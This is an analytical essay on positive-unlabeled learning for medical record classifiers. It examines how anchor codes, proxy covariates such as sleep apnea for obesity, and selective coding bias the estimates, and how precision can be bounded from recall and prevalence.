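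Sleep apnea has the largest weight of any covariate for obesity, so no single item in the record is enough to show whether a patient has an obesity code, and the classifier has to combine several weak predictors. But after division by the estimated δ, even a low raw score can be enough for the classifier to mark a patient. The researchers did not report their estimates of δ. If the estimate for obesity were 0.2, our patient's probability of obesity would be 25% without sleep apnea and 60% with it, so sleep apnea alone would make the patient a new positive.

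Zhou and colleagues comment that the strongest covariates make clinical sense, though they are often not the first to come to mind. Excess weight often causes sleep apnea, and doctors give albuterol to people who have trouble breathing. The vaccine is the best example because eligibility depends on age, so a patient who has had it is at least 65.

The inpatient classifier's positive weight for shortness of breath recorded at an outpatient visit is odder, because one would expect such a record to count against being an inpatient. The authors suggest that outpatients who are short of breath run a high risk of being admitted. That is a sensible way to predict future admission, but the concept is supposed to describe whether the patient is an inpatient now. The classifier also gives a positive weight to a saline drip, which is more direct evidence because hospitals normally give drips to inpatients.

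### What the authors conceded

The paper acknowledges that a learned concept may not perfectly represent the real one, and it offers two explanations for the low recall of some classifiers. The other covariates may contain too little information about the concept, or logistic regression may be too simple to use the information they contain. The authors did not try a more complex model to find out which.

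The COVID-19 study says the obesity classifier may mark patients as "obesity-like" based on other covariates "rather than learning whether they truly have obesity". It doesn't report observing this, and it adds that faithfulness is difficult to verify without manual review. It reports no chart review for any of the 21 concepts. It also says precision cannot be computed from known positives and unlabeled patients, so the only measures it gives for the classifiers themselves are recall and the number of new positives.

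For obesity, though, the researchers may have had an alternative to manual review. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) used COVID-19 records of 35,293 patients from what appears to be the same provider, and it lists body mass index, obesity and obstructive sleep apnea as separate covariates. So at least some patients had a body mass index on file, and the researchers could have counted how many of the new positives with a known value were at 30 or above.

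Body mass index can't have contributed much to the 2022 classifier, because it should have easily outweighed sleep apnea if it had been available for most patients. Either it wasn't among the 139 covariates or too few patients had a value. In the 2023 work, the researchers replaced missing values with the average, so a patient who had never been weighed would appear to be of average build. A comparison of body mass index would therefore have to leave out the filled-in values, and the patients with real measurements might not be typical of the rest. It would still have directly tested the "obesity-like" worry for part of the group.

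The last caveat concerns the anchors. An expert has to define each one by hand, and the authors' findings suggest that the random-labeling assumption, which they had called hard to verify, fails for fever and cough. Both symptoms were associated with lower risk in the risk model, and when the authors looked into the data, they found that these symptoms were most reliably recorded for outpatients. So whether a patient with a fever has the anchor depends on where the patient is, and the place of testing is one of the covariates.

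In a hypothetical example, the record notes a fever for 40% of the outpatients who have one but only 10% of the inpatients who do, and the two groups of feverish patients are equally large. The overall δ is then 25%. An outpatient who certainly has a fever gets a correct raw score of 0.40, which becomes 1.6 when divided by 0.25. An inpatient who certainly has a fever gets 0.10 / 0.25, or 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.5 the fever classifier does not mark this patient. The score depends partly on whether a patient has a fever and partly on how likely the record is to note it. A better estimate of δ would not fix this, because no single δ is right for both groups.

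### Later work

Zhou and colleagues published the study in the 2022 symposium proceedings of the American Medical Informatics Association, with the same main results as the preprint. They planned to integrate the models with the provider's systems and to study how well the concepts carry over to other hospitals.

Two of the study's authors soon worked on a closely related problem in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022). The rate of missing data often depends on record-keeping policy, so it can change between hospitals or years even when the patients stay much the same. The paper proves that when items go unrecorded at random, the best linear model for one place can do arbitrarily worse in another than predicting the average for everyone. It also derives a correction for linear models. The result is relevant to anchors because a hospital that codes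 obesity more diligently has a different δ. But the theory assumes that items go missing completely at random, and the evidence from the fever and cough records casts doubt on that assumption. The experiments also used synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

The 2023 paper is closer to the original study. Zhou, Chen and Lipton cite the earlier result that learned concepts held up better over time than the raw items in the record, but they offer no new evidence on whether the concepts had marked the right patients. Their own models for the Pennsylvania data used recorded items.

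In *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, Vogel and Cordier (2025) also applied several positive-unlabeled methods, in their case to find sepsis cases that hospitals had not coded, and judged one of the models effective. They relabeled cases at different thresholds and calculated the sepsis rate each threshold implied. Zhou's team reported counts only at a threshold of 0.5, so a reader can't tell whether most of the 2,157 new obesity patients were near-certain cases or scored just above 0.5.

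## How proxy covariates take the place of the concept

A model trained to predict a diagnosis code gives weight to anything in the record that helps predict it. Some of these items are evidence of the disease and others are only proxy covariates, but training rewards both equally.

### Where proxies come from

Many proxies are diseases associated with the concept, such as sleep apnea in the COVID-19 study's obesity classifier. Sleep apnea also has other causes, such as large tonsils, and most people with obesity have not been diagnosed with it.

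Treatments can also be proxies. In Halpern and colleagues' classifier for allergic reactions, the largest weight, 1.43, was on diphenhydramine, an antihistamine sold as Benadryl. That weight multiplies the odds of having the anchor by about four. Steroids such as prednisone also ranked high. Both kinds of drug treat allergic reactions, but doctors also give steroids for asthma and antihistamines for ordinary itching. Whether a drug is a proxy depends on the concept. Metformin is a proxy for diabetes, but a drug that suppresses the immune system can itself make a patient immunocompromised, and the concept "taking anticoagulants" is defined by use of the drug.

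Where a patient lives or gets care also leaves traces in the record. In the same emergency department, medication history was the most useful structured data for recognising nursing home residents. Halpern's team explains that these patients tend to have very long and detailed medication lists, a cue that few people would think to write into a rule. The length of the list probably reflects both the residents' poor health and the home's careful paperwork. The classifier could therefore misclassify a frail man who lives with his daughter and takes fifteen drugs, and miss a new resident who arrives without papers.

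Habits of documentation produce the strangest proxies. The table gives weights from the allergic reaction classifier for findings in the nurse's first note.

| Finding | Weight if the note records it as present | Weight if the note records it as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hives | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Rash | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Shortness of breath | Not among the top 20 | 0.71 |

The classifier for allergic reactions gives more weight to "no hives" than to "hives" as evidence of a reaction, because clinicians write down the absence of a finding only when it matters for a condition they have in mind. A nurse wouldn't note that a patient with a broken ankle has no hives, so the words "no hives" show that somebody was considering an allergic reaction. One of the anchors for this concept was the phrase "allergic reaction" in a note, which staff may also write when they only suspect one, so the classifier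 may partly detect suspected reactions. How often this happens is unknown, because allergic reaction was not one of the eight concepts that the team compared with physicians' answers.

Documentation can also supply good evidence. The classifier for needlestick injuries among staff relies on words such as "needle", "stuck", "glove", "washed" and "thumb". Each word means little alone, but staff write them together after an injury because the risk of catching HIV or hepatitis depends on these details.

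### Clinicians' actions as shortcuts

Treatments and notes both follow from what a clinician already thinks. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that a model can predict well by picking up these judgments, and that its users may then wrongly expect it to notice things before clinicians do. They cite work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models received only administrative data and a log of the care team's activity, with no laboratory values, vital signs or notes. These models came close to published results for models that used the full record.

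An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, had an AUC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators dropped every prediction made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar test, an updated version's AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Models therefore differ in how much they depend on clinicians' actions, and this dependence has to be measured for each one. Even then, the size of the drop is hard to interpret, because removing the later predictions also changes the mix of patients.

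The usual safeguard, checking that no input dates from after the moment of prediction, does not catch this problem because the blood test or antibiotic order was already in the record. Deleting the orders isn't enough either. Yang and colleagues point out that a worried clinician may also have staff measure the patient's vital signs, and those measurements look like ordinary physiology.

Sepsis models predict an event, whereas a concept classifier usually estimates a present state, but the same dependence limits what it can find. If a doctor has recognised diabetes and prescribed metformin but typed the diagnosis as text instead of coding it, the classifier can identify the patient from the prescription. If nobody has noticed the diabetes, there is no prescription, referral or note about the patient's feet. A classifier that relies on clinicians' actions will therefore recover uncoded diagnoses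 but tend to miss diabetes that nobody has diagnosed. That may be acceptable for a study of treated diabetes, but it is a serious defect in a program meant to find undiagnosed patients.

A classifier's dependence on which tests doctors ordered does no harm when the concept is itself a doctor's suspicion. One of the concepts that Halpern's team tested was a *suspected* heart problem, and a test ordered because of that suspicion is direct evidence of it.

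### Selective coding

A proxy gains extra weight if it goes along with the code as well as with the disease. The random-labeling assumption rules this out by giving everyone with the disease the same chance, δ, of having the code. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, drop that requirement and let the chance depend on the covariates. They call it the propensity score, e(x): the probability that a patient who has the concept and covariates x also has the anchor. A correct raw score is then

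g(x) = p(concept | x) × e(x)

and dividing it by δ gives

p(concept | x) × e(x) / δ

which is too high where e(x) is above δ and too low where it is below, as in the earlier example of fever in outpatients and inpatients.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sleep apnea. Of those 100, 60% are obese, and 40% of the obese ones have the obesity code. Of the other 900, 30% are obese, and only 10% of the obese ones have the code.

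| | Sleep apnea | No sleep apnea | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Have obesity | 60 | 270 | 330 |
| Have the code | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| True probability of obesity | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Raw score | 0.24 | 0.03 | |
| Raw score divided by the true δ | 1.55 | 0.19 | |

Obesity is twice as common in the sleep apnea group, but the obesity code is eight times as common, and the model learns the factor of eight. The last row uses the true δ (51 / 330, or 0.155), so its errors do not come from the inflated constant that the usual estimate produces.

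At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier marks only the sleep apnea group. It finds 24 of the 51 known positives (47% recall) but only 60 of all 330 obese patients (18%). The researcher can compute only the first figure, which overstates recall because people with sleep apnea are overrepresented among the known positives. Of the 76 marked patients who were not already known positives, 36 are obese and 40 are not.

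With one covariate, a classifier that had the true probabilities would also mark only the sleep apnea group at that threshold. The ranking of patients goes wrong once other evidence is available. Suppose nurses' notes mention an extra-large blood pressure cuff for another group, 80% of this group are obese, and 10% of those obese patients have the code. This group's raw score is 0.08, a third of the sleep apnea group's score, although its patients are more likely to be obese. A large cuff is far better evidence of body size than a breathing disorder is, but the classifier ranks it lower because the code rarely accompanies it.

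### Who gets the code for obesity

Obesity is a good concept for studying selective coding because researchers can compare the code with measured body mass index. *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding for the Identification of Patients* (Kuti, Richard and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 2.2 million American adults with private health insurance, including private Medicare plans. Of these, 966,427 had a body mass index of 30 or more. Only 39.4% of that group had an obesity code within 60 days of the measurement, and 54% had one within six months. Of the patients who had the code in the 60-day window, 95.6% were obese, so the code meets the first condition for an anchor very well. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim funded the study and employs some of its authors, while a contractor, Carelon Research, did the statistical analysis.

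Mocarski, Tian and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison earlier, in *Use of International Classification of Diseases, Ninth Revision Codes for Obesity*, using the records of 5.5 million patients, mostly from primary care, of whom 2.3 million were obese. The author list includes employees of Novo Nordisk, which sells weight-loss drugs. The table shows what share of obese patients had the code in each study. The figures for patients with and without sleep apnea in the newer study, and for those without it in the older one, were calculated from the published counts and percentages.

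| Patients with a body mass index of 30 or more | Mocarski and colleagues, 2014 data | Kuti and colleagues, 2021–22 data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 54% |
| Body mass index 30 to 34.9 | 17% | 44% |
| Body mass index 35 to 39.9 | 31% | 60% |
| Body mass index 40 or more | 50% | 74% |
| With sleep apnea | 46% | 67% |
| Without sleep apnea | 26% | 50% |

The difference between the two columns isn't evidence of a trend, since the studies used different populations, versions of the code list and time windows (three months on either side of the measurement in the older study, and six in the newer). Within each column, though, the code was clearly recorded more often for heavier patients and patients with sleep apnea.

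The supplement by Kuti and colleagues lists odds ratios for having the code, comparing obese patients who are alike in the other respects the researchers measured. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The highest ratios were for weight-loss drugs (4.63), diet counseling (3.47), a body mass index of 40 or more compared with 30 to 34.9 (3.11), and weight-loss surgery (3.01). Among accompanying diseases, sleep apnea had the highest ratio (1.43), followed by abnormal blood lipids (1.22). Asthma, acid reflux and type 2 diabetes each had a ratio of 1.04.

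Kuti and colleagues consider most of these effects too small to matter and conclude that undercoding is spread fairly evenly across patients. If so, the random-labeling assumption would be roughly right for obesity. Their numbers support that for diabetes and asthma taken individually. But the ratio of 1.43 for sleep apnea compares patients in the same weight class, which a classifier without body mass index can't do. Their figures imply an unadjusted ratio of about 2.0, and the older study's regression, which also left out body mass index, gave 2.16. The unadjusted ratio is more relevant to a classifier like the one in the COVID-19 study.

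A classifier also combines small effects, which multiply into larger ones. By the newer study's odds ratios, a patient with sleep apnea, abnormal lipids, prediabetes, a blood pressure drug and a recent visit to a cardiologist has about 2.9 times the odds of a code (1.43 × 1.22 × 1.16 × 1.10 × 1.32) as an otherwise similar patient with none of these.

Still, the invented example exaggerates the effect of sleep apnea by itself. In the example, obese patients with sleep apnea are four times as likely to have the code as obese patients without sleep apnea, but the real factor is 1.8 in the older study and 1.3 in the newer one. With the older study's rates of 46% and 26%, the code would be 3.5 times as common in the sleep apnea group instead of eight times, while obesity would still be twice as common.

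In the study by Mocarski and colleagues, 24% of obese patients with none of the 17 diagnoses in the Charlson index, a standard measure of serious illness, had an obesity code, compared with 37% of the sickest group. But some illnesses made the code less likely, with odds ratios of 0.87 for cancer, 0.74 for inflammatory bowel disease and 0.67 for HIV. The researchers mention that doctors could enter only four codes per visit, and weight may be left out when a patient has cancer. An obesity classifier trained on such codes would treat HIV as evidence against obesity, beyond any real difference in weight. The researchers also suggest that sleep apnea and obesity codes may occur together because certain clinicians are more likely to look for both.

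Age had opposite effects in the two studies. In the older one, obese patients under 45 had the code more often than those 65 and over (31% against 23%). In the newer one, patients aged 18 to 24 had it least often (39%) and those aged 65 to 74 most often (60%). Differences in coding habits could therefore lead two obesity classifiers to learn opposite associations with age, without any difference in who is obese.

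Both companies have an interest in showing that many people with obesity go unrecorded. *Who Gets a Code for Obesity?* (2024), by Kompaniyets, Pierce and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found the same pattern among 7.4 million children and teenagers. The share of children with obesity who had a code for it rose from 19.8% in 2014 to 40.8% in 2021. Those with severe obesity or a chronic disease were more likely to have one, and Kompaniyets and colleagues state that the errors are not random.

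*Identification of Patients With Obesity, Based on Their Comorbidities*, a conference abstract by Seitz, John and colleagues, shows the effect on a classifier. Its first author works at Novo Nordisk. The team trained a model to recognise obesity from accompanying diseases in the insurance claims of 3.2 million Germans, using the diagnosis code as the label. The AUC was 0.83 against the code. In the UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers, it was 0.76 against recorded diagnoses and 0.69 against measured body mass index. The change of country could explain the first drop but not the second, where only the measure of obesity changed. Seitz and colleagues infer that obese people without a diagnosis have fewer other diseases, which makes them harder for such a model to find. They still recommend the model for finding obese patients in claims data.

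### Why the bias is hard to remove

If we knew the chance of coding for each kind of patient, we could easily recover the true probabilities. In the sleep apnea example, we would divide 0.24 by 0.4 and 0.03 by 0.1 to get 0.60 and 0.30. Bekker and Davis note that a hospital with a fixed testing protocol might know these chances. Using coding rates from another study would be risky, because the effect of age reversed between the two obesity studies.

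When the chances of coding are unknown, the data alone can't determine them, just as they can't determine a single δ. Bekker and Davis therefore assume that the chance of coding depends only on certain covariates, which the researcher can name. They also assume that for every combination of those covariates, something else in the record makes the concept certain for some patients. Their method then alternates between estimating who has the concept and estimating who gets the label. For obesity, sleep apnea would have to be among the named covariates, so something in the record would also have to establish obesity for some patients *without* sleep apnea. A measured body mass index could do this, but researchers train these classifiers largely because that measurement is missing.

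Abandoning codes and training only on patients who had a definitive test can make the problem worse. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show this in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming the syndrome requires cardiac catheterization, an invasive test that doctors reserve for selected patients. An electrocardiogram (ECG) clearly shows some forms of the syndrome but may look normal in others.

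Suppose 10% of patients with a normal ECG and 10% of those with an abnormal one have a form of the disease that an ECG can't show. Another 20% of patients with an abnormal ECG have a form that it can. The true risk is then 10% with a normal ECG and 30% with an abnormal one. Doctors test everyone whose ECG is abnormal. Among 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, they test 90 of the 100 who have the disease, because the symptoms are alarming, and 90 of the 900 who don't. Half of the tested patients with a normal ECG therefore have the disease, compared with 30% of those with an abnormal one. A model trained only on tested patients learns to predict a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one.

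Schubert and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data. They trained three ECG models on catheterized patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Among such patients, the models' AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for a major cardiac event or death within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, so higher scores went with lower risk. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, did worst, at 0.31. Models trained on types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71. Cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease because they also have other causes, but the contrast between the training targets fits the explanation.

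Anchor learning is less prone to this problem because it counts untested patients as 0 instead of leaving them out. In the invented ECG example, this ranks the two groups correctly, since 9% of the patients with a normal ECG and 30% of those with an abnormal one would have a confirmed diagnosis. Selective labels still look hard to correct from the record. In the study's simulation, weighting patients by their chance of being tested restored useful predictions only if the weights included the clinical information that the model couldn't see. Doctors deciding whether to code obesity also have information that the classifier lacks, because they can see the patient.

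### Is all diagnosis guesswork from signs?

A defender of these classifiers can reply that doctors also infer diseases from signs. Doctors can't see pneumonia directly, so they diagnose it from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray. A classifier that infers obesity from sleep apnea seems to be doing the same.

Inferring a condition from its signs is unavoidable, but some signs are more likely than others to appear without the condition. Diabetes produces high blood glucose, and people without diabetes mostly have normal glucose. Sleep apnea, however, can occur without obesity, as when large tonsils cause it in a thin patient. The difference is one of degree, since steroids can raise glucose in people without diabetes, and excess weight causes much sleep apnea. A doctor who sees sleep apnea can also weigh the patient to check for obesity, while the classifier can only infer it.

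Only patients who have the concept or the proxy, but not both, can show which of the two a classifier detects. The 1,000 patients from the sleep apnea example divide as follows.

| | Patients | A faithful classifier | A classifier that detects sleep apnea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity and sleep apnea | 60 | Marks | Marks |
| Neither | 630 | Does not mark | Does not mark |
| Sleep apnea without obesity | 40 | Does not mark | Marks |
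| Obesity without sleep apnea | 270 | Marks | Does not mark |

The sleep apnea detector is right about 690 of the 1,000 patients and wrong about the other 310. To test a real obesity classifier in this way, researchers would check whether it gives higher scores to obese people who have no other disease than to people of normal weight who have sleep apnea.

In the 2014 data, 91% of obese patients had no recorded sleep apnea, and 59% had none of the diagnoses in the Charlson index. Seitz's team found an AUC of 0.69 against measured body mass index. That figure is affected both when the model marks thin people who are ill as obese and when it misses obese people who are otherwise well, so it doesn't show which error is more common.

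Testing the other routes requires different patients. For the allergic reaction classifier, these are people who received an antihistamine and a note saying "no hives" but had actually had a panic attack, and people who had a real reaction but left before anyone treated it. For nursing home residence, they are people with long medication lists who live at home. A classifier can pass the test for one proxy and fail it for another, so someone who knows the disease has to choose which disagreements between proxy and concept to check. The largest weights are a sensible place to start.

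A classifier can fail the test even when selective coding is not to blame. The record of an obese person who is otherwise healthy and has never been weighed may contain nothing that points to obesity. *Development and Validation of a Claims-Based Model to Predict Categories of Obesity* describes a model whose labels came from measured body mass index, so gaps in coding could not distort the labels. The model used more than 90 variables, including codes related to body mass index, but its AUC for a value of 30 or more was only 0.75 among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, and 0.66 among those on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Better labels would remove the bias toward patients whose doctors code readily, but an obesity classifier would still have to find most of its patients through their other illnesses.

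## What recall and the number of newly marked patients can show

The obesity classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained marked 264 of the 433 known positives in the test set, a recall of 0.610. It also marked 2,157 other patients. Recall concerns patients who have the concept, as known positives do, so a researcher can measure it by hiding the code and counting how many of them the classifier still marks.

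Precision is the share of marked patients who are obese. The classifier marked 2,421 patients, of whom 264 are known to be obese, and nobody has established whether the other 2,157 are. The data contain no confirmed negatives, so they cannot show that any mark is wrong. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

Recall alone is a poor guide because a classifier can raise it by marking more patients. A classifier that marks everyone has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the prevalence of the concept. A milder form of this can happen by accident because the usual estimate of δ is too low. This inflates every probability, so more patients pass the threshold, and both recall and the number of new positives rise. The fever classifier, for example, recovered 83% of its known positives, but it marked 53% of the test set, and marking the same number of patients at random would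 have recovered about 53%.

*Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 papers that proposed methods of this kind. Only seven reported recall and five reported precision. Saunders and Freitas want to see both, because a researcher can easily maximize one by letting the other fall. Forty-two of the papers used fully labeled data and hid some of the labels, so the researchers could count every mistake. With real unlabeled patients, precision can only be estimated, and the estimate depends on the random-labeling assumption.

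### How prevalence turns recall into precision

Take N patients, of whom a share π have the concept, and a classifier that marks a share m of all N. Then π × N patients have the concept, and the classifier marks recall × π × N of these. It marks m × N patients altogether. Dividing the correct marks by all the marks gives

precision = π × recall / m

This is arithmetic and holds for any classifier. We need the random-labeling assumption to estimate recall, because the formula uses recall among *all* patients with the concept and we can measure it only among those with the code. If having the code doesn't depend on the covariates, the known positives are a random sample of everyone with the concept, and the classifier should find about the same share of both groups. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give the same formula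 for unlabeled patients, with prevalence and the share marked calculated only among those patients.

For obesity, only the prevalence, π, is unknown. The test set had about 9,375 patients, so m is 2,421 / 9,375, or 25.8%. Recall divided by m is 2.36, so the classifier marks known positives 2.36 times as often as it marks patients in general. Random marking would give a ratio of 1. Precision is therefore 2.36 times the prevalence.

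| Prevalence of obesity | Obese patients in the test set | Precision among all 2,421 marked | Precision among the 2,157 new positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (only coded patients are obese) | 433 | 11% | 0% |
| 20% | 1,875 | 47% | 41% |
| 33% | 3,094 | 78% | 75% |
| 42% | 3,971 | 100% | 100% |

The last column leaves out the known positives, whose status was never in doubt. At a prevalence of 33%, for instance, 2,661 obese patients have no code. If the classifier finds 61% of them, 1,622 of its new positives are correct. Under the random-labeling assumption, prevalence can't be higher than 42%, because a higher value would put precision above 100%.

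### Obesity in Pennsylvania

Official figures for the state are close to the third row. CDC's *Prevalence of Obesity Based on Self-Reported Weight and Height Among US Adults* (2025) gives 33.2% of Pennsylvania's adults for 2019 (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 34.7%). *How Pennsylvania Ranks for Obesity*, from HAP, the state's hospital association, gives 33.4% for 2021, which falls within the study period. At a prevalence of 33.4%, precision is 79% among all marked patients and 76% among the new positives. About 1,650 of the 2,157 new positives would be obese and about 510 would not.

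The obesity rate in the test set may differ from the state's rate. The state survey collects height and weight by telephone, and people tend to overstate their height and understate their weight, which would make the survey's rate too low. If the true rate were 38%, precision would be 90%. But 9% of the COVID-19 patients were under 20, and *Pennsylvania*, a state profile by the health policy group Trust for America's Health (TFAH), puts obesity at 15.5% among children aged 6 to 17. Applying that rate to everyone under 20 lowers prevalence to about 32% and precision to 75%. Many of the patients were also in hospital when they took the test, which probably raises the rate, though some serious illnesses cause weight loss. If 2,157 is the total number of marked patients, as one sentence in the study suggests, precision is 89% at a prevalence of 33.4%.

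The classifier marked five new patients as positive for every known one, but that ratio is not evidence that it marked too many. At the state's obesity rate, about 3,130 people in the test set would be obese, and only 433 had the anchor. That leaves about 2,700 obese patients without the anchor, more than the classifier added. Many of the new positives may be obese patients whose codes were missing.

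On this calculation, only 14% of obese patients had the anchor, but Mocarski and colleagues found a code for 28% in their records, and Kuti and colleagues found one for 54%. If the 28% figure also held in Pennsylvania, the 433 codes would imply a prevalence of 16.5% and a precision of 39%. Such a low prevalence is hard to believe in a state where a third of adults are obese, so it is more likely that this study's records captured obesity unusually badly.

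Even a plausible total would not show that the classifier marked the right people. Marking 2,421 patients at random would give the same total, and only a third of them would be obese. We can rule out random marking because it would have recovered 26% of the known positives, and the classifier recovered 61%. But that evidence comes only from patients with codes, who tend to be heavier and are more likely to have sleep apnea. Suppose the classifier finds 61% of obese patients with a code but only 40% of those without one. Then about 1,080 of the new positives would be right, or 50%, compared with 76% if it found 61% of both groups. The numbers that Zhou's team published would be the same in either case.

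### Diabetes and weakened immunity

The diabetes classifier appeared much more selective. It recovered 461 of 834 known positives, a recall of 0.553, and added only 594 patients, so it marked 11.3% of the test set. Its precision is 4.9 times the prevalence of known positives in the test set, a far higher ratio than the obesity classifier's. Multiplying that ratio by 13.3%, the share of Pennsylvania's adults who had diabetes in 2024 according to TFAH, gives a precision of 65%.

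Among the new positives alone, however, precision is 38%. At a prevalence of 13.3%, about 1,250 people in the test set have diabetes, and 834 of them already have the anchor, so about 410 remain to be found. Even if the classifier had found all of them, at least 180 of its 594 new positives would be wrong.

So the classifier that added five patients for each known one may have been right about most of them, while the one that added fewer than one for each known patient may have been mostly wrong. We can interpret the number of new positives only by comparing it with the number of patients whose codes are missing. The diabetes result also depends heavily on prevalence. The survey figure presumably counts only people who know they have diabetes, and the disease is probably more common among hospital patients than in the state as a whole. If prevalence were 18%, precision among the new positives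 would be 79%.

If only half of the 909 patients newly marked as immunocompromised were marked correctly, about 15% of the test set would be immunocompromised. That is roughly twice the highest share that Leston and colleagues reported for the general population, and it seems high even for COVID-19 patients. Over-marking is therefore a more plausible explanation here than it is for obesity.

### Concepts whose true answer is on record

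Old age and inpatient status can serve as a check within the study if their anchors are correct for nearly everyone. The counts suggest that they are. The old-age anchor is about as common as a recorded age of 60 or more. The inpatient anchor covers 41.8% of the test set, and 42.3% of the cohort took the test as inpatients.

The old-age classifier marked 3,166 patients, and 3,158 had the anchor. The totals nearly match because the classifier missed 139 patients with the anchor and marked 147 without it, so the errors almost cancel. If the anchor is complete, the classifier's precision is 95%.

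For inpatients, precision is at least 94%, because 3,813 of the 4,040 marked patients have the anchor. If 45% of the roughly 650 people with no recorded place of testing were inpatients, as among everyone else, overall prevalence would be 45% and the formula would give a precision of 101%, just above the possible maximum. Either fewer than 45% of these people were inpatients, or the classifier is less likely to find inpatients whose place of testing is missing.

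Both classifiers pass, but the test is easy because their covariates are far more informative than those for obesity. The anchors are also nearly complete, so few labels were missing. Zhou's team could have made the test harder by hiding most of the recorded ages, as Saunders and Freitas describe for artificial datasets, and by removing any covariates that encode age.

### Bounds and corrections

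A single estimate of precision leaves out the uncertainty about recall and prevalence. In *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2015) turn both uncertainties into bounds. They rank all patients by score and see where the known positives fall. If the known positives are a random sample of all positives, the hidden ones should fall in about the same places. By resampling the known positives many times, Claesen's team estimates a range for the share of hidden positives above any threshold. Given the total number of hidden positives, they can use each end of that range to fill in a complete table of right and wrong marks. The two tables give a lower and an upper bound on precision, or on any other measure calculated from such a table.

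The method needs an outside estimate of that total. Claesen and colleagues say the medical literature can supply one for diabetes in insurance data, and they recommend running the calculation with a low and a high value. In a rough version for obesity, with 433 known positives, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 0.56 to 0.66. If prevalence is between 30% and 38%, precision is between 65% and 96%. Most of that range comes from not knowing the prevalence and would remain even with a larger sample of known positives.

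Claesen's team tested the bounds on a public forest cover dataset, using 1,000 known positives and 39,000 examples that they treated as unlabeled but had true labels for. The bounds followed the true curves closely, but were wider for precision than for the false positive rate (the share of negatives that a classifier marks).

Counting all unlabeled patients as negative gives a pessimistic result and can also change which of two models looks better. In one of Claesen's examples, the second model has the higher AUC (0.732 versus 0.725) when all unlabeled cases count as negative, but the first has the higher AUC (0.755 versus 0.747) if 10% of them are really positive.

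Jain's team corrects the AUC directly. Suppose a researcher computes it by comparing known positives with unlabeled patients, of whom a share α have the concept. In a share α of the comparisons, then, both patients have the concept, and the known positive scores higher only half the time. The measured value is therefore

measured AUC = (1 − α) × true AUC + α / 2

and solving for the true value gives

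true AUC = (measured AUC − α / 2) / (1 − α)

With α at 30%, a measured AUC of 0.75 becomes 0.86. This again requires the known positives to be a random sample.

A second version of the correction allows for wrong codes. In the data of Kuti and colleagues, 95.6% of patients with an obesity code were obese. If the same was true in Pennsylvania, the classifier's recall rises from 0.61 to 0.63, and precision among the new positives from 76% to about 80%, because some of the coded patients it did not mark were not obese. The correction assumes that wrong codes are assigned to non-obese patients at random. They are probably assigned to patients who are just under the limit and whose records resemble those of obese patients, so the true adjustment should be smaller.

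The accuracy of these corrections depends on the accuracy of the prevalence used. On twelve public datasets, Jain and colleagues generally came close to the true AUC. On a set of bank records, however, the true AUC was 0.884 and the uncorrected one was 0.842, an error of 0.042. The corrected values were off by 0.007 on average when they used the true prevalence, but by 0.09 or more when the prevalence was estimated from the data, which was worse than leaving the AUC uncorrected.

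Jain's team notes that a corrected AUC above 1 may mean that the assumptions don't hold. The same is true of a precision above 100%. In the earlier invented example of selective coding, the classifier marked 10% of patients and found 47% of known positives but only 18% of all obese patients. With a prevalence of 33%, the formula gives a precision of 155%, although the true precision is 60%. The estimate of 79% for the real obesity classifier is not impossible, but a less extreme bias could still have distorted it.

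### Estimates compared with charts

Unlike the other teams, Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates of precision with patients' charts. They studied primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands raise blood pressure by producing too much of the hormone aldosterone. It causes an estimated 5% of hypertension and is treatable by surgery or drugs, but doctors often miss it. The researchers took 6,319 patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system whose doctors had ordered an aldosterone test, and used the 3,579 with complete data for the final model. The anchor was a record of surgery for the disease or of adrenal vein sampling, an invasive test used to prepare for surgery. It identified 101 of the 3,579 patients, or 2.8%.

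Zhang's team estimates δ and the model's weights together by maximum likelihood. If a patient with covariates x has the disease with probability p(x), that patient has the anchor with probability δ × p(x) and lacks it with probability 1 − δ × p(x). The program takes the probability that matches each patient's record, multiplies these across all patients, and searches for the weights and the δ that make the product largest.

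Raw scores alone can't distinguish a rare disease from a poorly labeled one, so this method also assumes a logistic curve, which climbs towards 1 as the evidence accumulates. The share of patients with the anchor should therefore level off at δ among those with the strongest evidence. If the model has no strong evidence, its predictions never get near that level, and its estimate of δ is a guess.

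Zhang's first model, which used only age, sex, race, blood pressure and similar facts, estimated the prevalence at 30% and δ at 0.10. After the researchers added laboratory results, diagnosis codes and words from notes, and dropped the covariates that contributed little, the estimates were 8% and 0.37.

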